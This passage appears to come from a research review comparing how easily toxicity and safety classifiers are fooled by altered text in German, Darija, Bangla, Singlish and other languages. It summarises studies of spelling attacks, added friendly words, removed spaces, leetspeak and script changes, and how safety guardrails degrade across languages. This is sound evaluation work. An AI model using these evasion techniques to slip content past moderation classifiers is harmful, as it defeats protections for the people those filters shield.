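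*Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell et al., 2018) compared models on translations of the same European texts and found that they predicted some languages less well than others. Cotterell and colleagues suspected that the cause was inflection, the way words change form to mark things like case and tense. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke et al., 2019) extended the comparison to 69 languages and could not reproduce the link with inflection. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) found that differences between types of language shrank most when the training sets were the same size, after adjusting for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content.

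This work is evidence against a large inherent disadvantage for German, but it only measures how well models predict ordinary text, and a language could be easy to predict and still have features that help an attacker. Anyone who attributes a gap to German itself should therefore name the feature and the attacks it would affect. Long compounds might make inserting spaces more effective and removing them less effective. A gap of the same size for every kind of attack would not fit that explanation.

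Researchers can test the effect of a feature such as compounding within German, using a single classifier. They could compare compound insults, such as "Schwachkopf", with simple ones of the same strength, such as "Idiot", and apply the same attack to both. Since one classifier handles all the sentences, its architecture and overall training can't cause a difference. The words should be about equally common in the training data. Otherwise, a compound might be easier to disguise just because it is rare.

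Another approach is to translate the attacked German text into English and give it to the English classifier. If the English classifier is as hard to fool with these translations as with English originals, the problem was the German classifier rather than the German language. However, the translation program may correct a misspelt insult, which makes the classifier look more robust, or drop the insult, which makes it look weaker. To measure this effect, researchers can translate attacked English texts into German and back, then see how much the scores change. They should also score translations of the clean texts, since *Toxic Bias* found that Perspective scores clean German text higher than its English translation.

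### Equal robustness with unequal training

Wunderlin inferred from similar results in the two languages that the German model was not less advanced. This would not follow even if an equivalence test had confirmed that the results were the same, because the effects of training and language can cancel out. Suppose weaker training raises the attack success rate on the German classifier by 10 percentage points, but the attack works by removing spaces, and exposure to long German compounds lowers the rate by 10 points. The two classifiers would then have the same rate even though the German one was trained less well, and another attack could reveal the difference.

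Attacks so strong that they fool every classifier, or so weak that they fool none, also hide differences between classifiers. In Wunderlin's main experiment, leetspeak reduced the F1-scores of both systems to zero, although they had different architectures and training data. Researchers who want to compare training should therefore choose attacks that succeed on some texts and fail on others, and test them at several strengths.

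Markert and colleagues got such a result in the speech study. They judged the English and German programs equally robust to the attack that hid the noise from human ears, although the English program had trained on six times as much speech.

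## Whether robustness follows resources across more languages

Researchers need results from many languages to show that classifiers get easier to fool as a language's resources shrink. A gap between English and German wouldn't be enough, even if it were proven and caused by training. The results published so far show no steady trend. Classifiers are usually less accurate on clean text in languages with very little data, but in the few tests on altered text, they do at least as well in some languages with less data than German as they do in German.

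### What a comparison of many languages needs

Two languages can't show a trend, because a straight line fits any two points. In a study of resources, the sample size is the number of languages, however many sentences each one has. If resources had no effect, the ranking of four languages by robustness would still match their ranking by resources, or its exact reverse, in 2 of 24 cases, or 8 per cent. For five languages the figure is 2 of 120, or 1.7 per cent. A study therefore needs at least five languages to reach significance at the 5 per cent level, and with only five the match must be perfect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a weaker trend, with a correlation of 0.6, researchers need about 20 languages.

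The languages also have to differ widely in resources. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a paper on rewriting toxic text politely, sorts 15 languages into three tiers. German is in the top tier with English, and the lowest contains only Amharic, Tatar and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English). *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a safety classifier, machine-translated its attack tests into German and seven other language varieties, including Japanese, Dutch and Canadian French. None of the eight is low-resource, so even good results from such a test would be weak evidence about whether robustness follows resources.

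A simple model of the trend is:

R = a + b × log₁₀(documents) + s + f + m + e

R is a language's robustness, and b is how much it changes when a language has ten times as much text. The other terms are the effects of script (s), language family (f) and model (m), and a remainder (e). If a study leaves out s, f or m, their effects can end up in b:

- **Script.** Many lower-resource languages don't use the Latin alphabet, so a spelling attack written for English has to change or doesn't apply at all.
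- **Language family.** A multilingual model can apply what it has learned from English more easily to a close relative such as German.
- **Model.** If each language has its own classifier, a difference between languages may only be a difference between developers.

Translation quality can distort the trend too, because translation systems tend to be worse in low-resource languages and so lose more insults there.

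### One hostile phrase in eight languages

In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) made an early attempt at such a comparison. They took the phrase "I hate you", added up to nine positive words and recorded the toxicity score after each one. If a model scored the bare phrase below 0.5, they used a version with an extra insult. Native speakers translated the phrase and the positive words into German and six other languages.

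The German classifier's score fell from 0.819 to 0.531 after one word and to 0.432 after two. Of the 11 classifiers that scored the English phrase above 0.5, nine fell below 0.5 after one to eight words, and two stayed above 0.5 through all nine words. Three of the 11 fell at least as fast as the German classifier, so the German result was weaker than most of the English ones but within their range.

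Detoxify doesn't cover German, but it allows a fairer comparison of other languages because it uses the same design for all of them. The document counts below come from *Translate, then Detect*.

| Language | Web documents (millions) | Score without added words | Words needed to fall below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.973 | 9 |
| Spanish | 406 | 0.943 | 4 |
| French | 333 | 0.749 | 7 |
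| Portuguese | 190 | 0.983 | 6 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.977 | more than 9 |

Turkish has the least text of the five languages but was the most robust, with a score of 0.622 after nine words. The rank correlation between number of documents and robustness is −0.3, which is weakly negative where the theory predicts a positive correlation, and is far from significant with only five languages.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the language. Scores from two Russian-only classifiers fell below 0.5 after a single word, while Detoxify's scores in Russian took nine words to fall that far.

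These results come from a single phrase, and the scores don't fall steadily as friendly words are added. The French score dropped below 0.5 after seven words but rose back to 0.511 after nine, and the German score rose from 0.305 after three words to 0.484 after eight. Another insult, or the same words in another order, could have changed the ranking. The attack may also make a model look more robust in languages it handles poorly, because friendly words can offset an insult only if the model has learned to associate them with friendly text. Turkish, for example, could look robust because Detoxify handles it less well.

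The longer tables in the paper's appendix are the better source for these results. In the main text's short table, the French and Turkish columns contain the same numbers that the appendix gives for a Spanish and a Russian classifier. The appendix is probably right, since another of its tables lists the Russian classifier by its full name with the same starting score. A reader who relied on the short table would think that the Turkish classifier failed after one word.

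Berezin and colleagues also tried the attack on Perspective, in English. The phrase they tested scored 0.899 with one positive word and still scored 0.853 with 16. Positive words alone hardly changed the score for this phrase, which suggests that removing the spaces caused much of the effect in Wunderlin's test.

### Spelling changes in ten languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* uses far more sentences: 36,582 in ten languages, about 70 per cent of them hateful. Its developers hired one native speaker per language, each with experience of hate speech research or annotation, to write short test sentences with a clear correct label. The writers adapted an English set instead of translating it literally, especially where it used idioms, slurs or swear words. Most sentences come from templates with a gap for the name of a group, such as women or refugees. German needed separate templates for number,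 gender and grammatical case. Three more native speakers checked each sentence.

The developers then tested XTC, their classifier built on a multilingual language model and trained on labelled tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, with no labelled German. Eight of the languages share five tests with altered spelling: swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces, spaces between letters, and leetspeak. The table gives simple averages of the published accuracies for these five tests and for the 13 tests with unaltered hateful sentences. The last column gives the share of neutral sentences about protected groups that XTC wrongly flagged.

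| Language | Labelled training data | Unaltered hate detected | Altered hate detected | Neutral sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Yes | 87% | 91% | 43% |
| French | No | 86% | 87% | 33% |
| German | No | 84% | 86% | 32% |
| Hindi | No | 82% | 85% | 51% |
| Dutch | No | 80% | 81% | 33% |
| Italian | Yes | 81% | 80% | 16% |
| Spanish | Yes | about 76% | about 76% | about 32% |
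| Polish | No | 71% | 69% | 11% |

The detection rate for altered hate does not rise with either labelled training data or raw text. It averages 82 per cent both in the three languages with labelled training data and in the five without. Across the six languages for which *Translate, then Detect* gives a document count, the rank correlation between that count and the detection rate is −0.2. Hindi has about a twentieth as much web text as German, yet their detection rates are almost the same. The Hindi test sentences are in Latin letters, though, so a count of Hindi web pages is a poor measure of how much similar text the model had seen.

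How often XTC flagged harmless sentences, shown in the last column, is a better explanation. XTC tended to detect more altered hate in the languages where it also flagged more harmless sentences (correlation of about 0.7). Hindi looks robust partly because XTC flagged half of the neutral sentences, and Polish looks weak partly because XTC flagged very little. Setting a separate threshold for each language would remove some of these differences.

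In every language, the figures for altered and unaltered hate are within four percentage points of each other. Most of the differences between languages therefore exist before anyone changes the spelling. The unaltered tests include harder material, such as slurs and implied abuse, so this isn't a true before-and-after comparison. The developers point out that the languages aren't strictly comparable either, because the sentences aren't literal translations.

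Accuracy on single attacks varies more than the averages. In German, it ranged from 81 per cent with missing spaces to 94 per cent with leetspeak. With spaces between the letters, it was 86 per cent in German but 61 per cent in Dutch, a closely related language. With missing spaces, accuracy was also 81 per cent in Dutch, but between 91 and 95 per cent in French, Italian and Portuguese. German and Dutch both form long compounds, so these results don't support the idea that compounds prepare a classifier for text without spaces.

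Changing the script reduced detection more than most misspellings did. XTC detected 83 per cent of the hateful Arabic sentences with repeated letters but only 61 per cent of those in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters and digits. In Mandarin, it detected 89 per cent when a character was replaced by one that sounds the same, and 77 per cent when a word was replaced by its Latin spelling.

In February 2022, the same year as Wunderlin's test, the developers also tested Perspective's Identity Attack score in the three languages for which it was available. With a threshold of 0.5, the F1-score averaged over both classes was 0.695 in German, 0.659 in Portuguese and 0.654 in Italian. German, which has more web text than the other two, scored slightly higher. These scores cover all the tests, most of which have normal spelling, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifier resists attacks.

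### Clean accuracy in 17 languages

*Translate, then Detect* has the widest range of resources, from Amharic to Russian, but it measures only accuracy on clean text. Its researchers compared three ways of classifying a comment:

1. Use a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test.
2. Use a classifier trained on data from elsewhere, which is all that most languages have.
3. Translate the comment into English and use an English classifier.

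Translation beat the second method in 13 of the 16 languages where the researchers could compare them. This count somewhat overstates translation's advantage, because the researchers picked the best result for each language and had more combinations to choose from for translation. With a single fixed classifier, translation did better in 12 of 16.

In German, the AUC was 0.81 with the first method, 0.67 with the second and 0.82 with the third. A site without a German classifier for its kind of comments could therefore do just as well by translating them. But the second method's 0.67 is a poor result for a language with so much text. Of the nine languages with more than 40 million web documents, only Ukrainian scored lower.

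The results follow resources only roughly. With translation, those nine languages have AUCs from 0.79 to 0.96. Seven of the other eight score between 0.44 and 0.67. The eighth, Amharic, has the fewest documents of all and the highest AUC, at 0.99. Five of the seven weak results are below 0.5, and all five come from a single dataset of Indian languages. An AUC below 0.5 means that harmless texts tend to score higher than toxic ones, which points to a problem with the dataset or its labels as well as to scarce resources. The researchers warn that each language's data has its own source and definition of toxicity, and that their findings describe general trends rather than individual languages.

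Translation helped more in languages with more resources, for all four translation systems. This finding is less affected by the problem above because it compares two methods on the same texts. Translating everything into English could therefore widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages.

A method that wins on clean comments could still lose on disguised ones if the translation system misreads a misspelt insult.

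Clean accuracy doesn't follow resources closely in other studies either. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Building Robust Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites a comparison of three general language models on 5,000 texts per language. The best F1-score was 0.912 in English, 0.877 in Spanish and 0.768 in German, even though German has slightly more web text than Spanish.

### Moroccan Arabic

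Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco, has no standard spelling, and its speakers borrow freely from Berber, French and Spanish. They write it in Arabic or Latin letters, and in Latin letters they use digits such as 3 and 7 for sounds that the alphabet lacks. Digits inside words, which are a way to attack classifiers in German, are therefore normal in Darija.

Abdellaoui, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Offensive Language Detection in a Low-Resource Setting with a Robustness Perspective*, trained classifiers on Darija and then attacked them. The best had an F1-score of 0.85 on clean text. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Building Robust Offensive Language Detection*, a follow-up on the same dialect, lists the success rates of their spelling attacks:

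| Change to the text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Dots between letters | 29% |
| Spaces between letters | 24% |
| Random noise in place of a character | 18% |
| One character changed | 17% |
| Space between two words deleted | 16% |
| Vowels repeated | 13% |

These rates are far below the 73 and 93.5 per cent that Khan and colleagues reported for character attacks on German classifiers, although Darija has much less data. But only the German attacks had access to the classifiers' internal workings, so the comparison can't show that Darija classifiers are more robust. The Darija figures also count harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flagged after the change.

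Darija also lacks only some resources. *Moroccan Darija Offensive Language Detection Dataset* (Ibrahimi and Mourhir, 2024) describes a collection of 20,402 labelled sentences, 7,717 of them offensive, which is twice as many texts as the German DeTox dataset has. But Darija lacks raw text and basic tools, so attacks that replace words with synonyms are hard to build. This can make its classifiers look more robust than they are.

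The follow-up study tested newer language models on Darija. GPT-4o Mini did best, with an F1-score of 0.88, which rose to 0.91 after training on attacked text. Before this training, attacks succeeded up to 30 per cent of the time. The training raised resistance by an average of 20.89 per cent. As with the German GAHD dataset, the right training data improved the classifier even though the language's overall resources had not changed.

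### Recent moderation and safety classifiers

Much of the newest work concerns safety classifiers, which screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. These classifiers detect dangerous requests as well as abuse, so their results apply only partly to toxicity classifiers. Few studies test altered text in both German and a low-resource language, and most focus on one language.

*BanglaShield* (2026) tested classifiers on Bangla written in Bangla script, written in Latin letters, and mixed with words from other languages. PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier, missed 32.7 per cent of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4 per cent of those in Latin letters. IndicGuard missed 30.3 and 62.9 per cent. The language was the same in both scripts, so its overall resources can't explain the difference between them.

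The researchers also trained models on one form of written Bangla and tested them on the others. Models trained on Bangla script or on mixed text did well on both, with F1-scores between 0.76 and 0.87, but scored only 0.39 and 0.43 on Latin letters. Their own classifier missed at most 1 per cent of unsafe prompts in any form. For Bangla, then, performance depended on whether the training data included the form in which people wrote, which a single count of documents per language does not show.

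*LionGuard 2* (2025) shows something similar for Singlish. Its developers made five copies of each test text and added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case. Their classifier, made for Singapore, fell from an F1-score of 0.871 to 0.856. OpenAI's moderation service fell from 0.640 to 0.522, although OpenAI has far more data overall. The earlier LionGuard rose from 0.584 to 0.642, perhaps because the noise made it flag more texts. The new version did less well in Tamil, but this may have nothing to do with spelling, since the noise test covered only Singlish.

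*PL-Guard* (2025) is a good example of how to test a single language. It labelled 900 Polish texts and made a second copy with typing errors, scanning errors, swapped letters and changed accents. Accents matter more in Polish than in English, so an attack copied from English would have left them unchanged. Similar pairs of datasets in 20 languages, with attacks suited to each language's spelling and checked by native readers, would provide the comparison that is still missing.

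Training a classifier on more languages can also create a new weakness. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns against training data in which a language or script appears only as a disguise for harmful prompts. If all the Tamil examples are attacks, the classifier may learn to treat Tamil as a sign of abuse, just as it may with odd spelling, and flag harmless Tamil text.

The largest recent comparison concerns chatbots that refuse harmful requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Their statistical model separates how safe a chatbot is overall, how hard a prompt is to refuse, how hard a language is for chatbots to process, and any extra gap for a particular prompt in a particular language. They expected safety to be worse in low-resource languages, but 22 of the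 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English. That share may differ for toxicity classifiers, because a chatbot can fail to answer a harmful request when it processes the language poorly, whereas a classifier doesn't answer requests at all. But if more than a third of the configurations go against the trend, a researcher who tests only one or two models per language could easily find the opposite of what holds for most.
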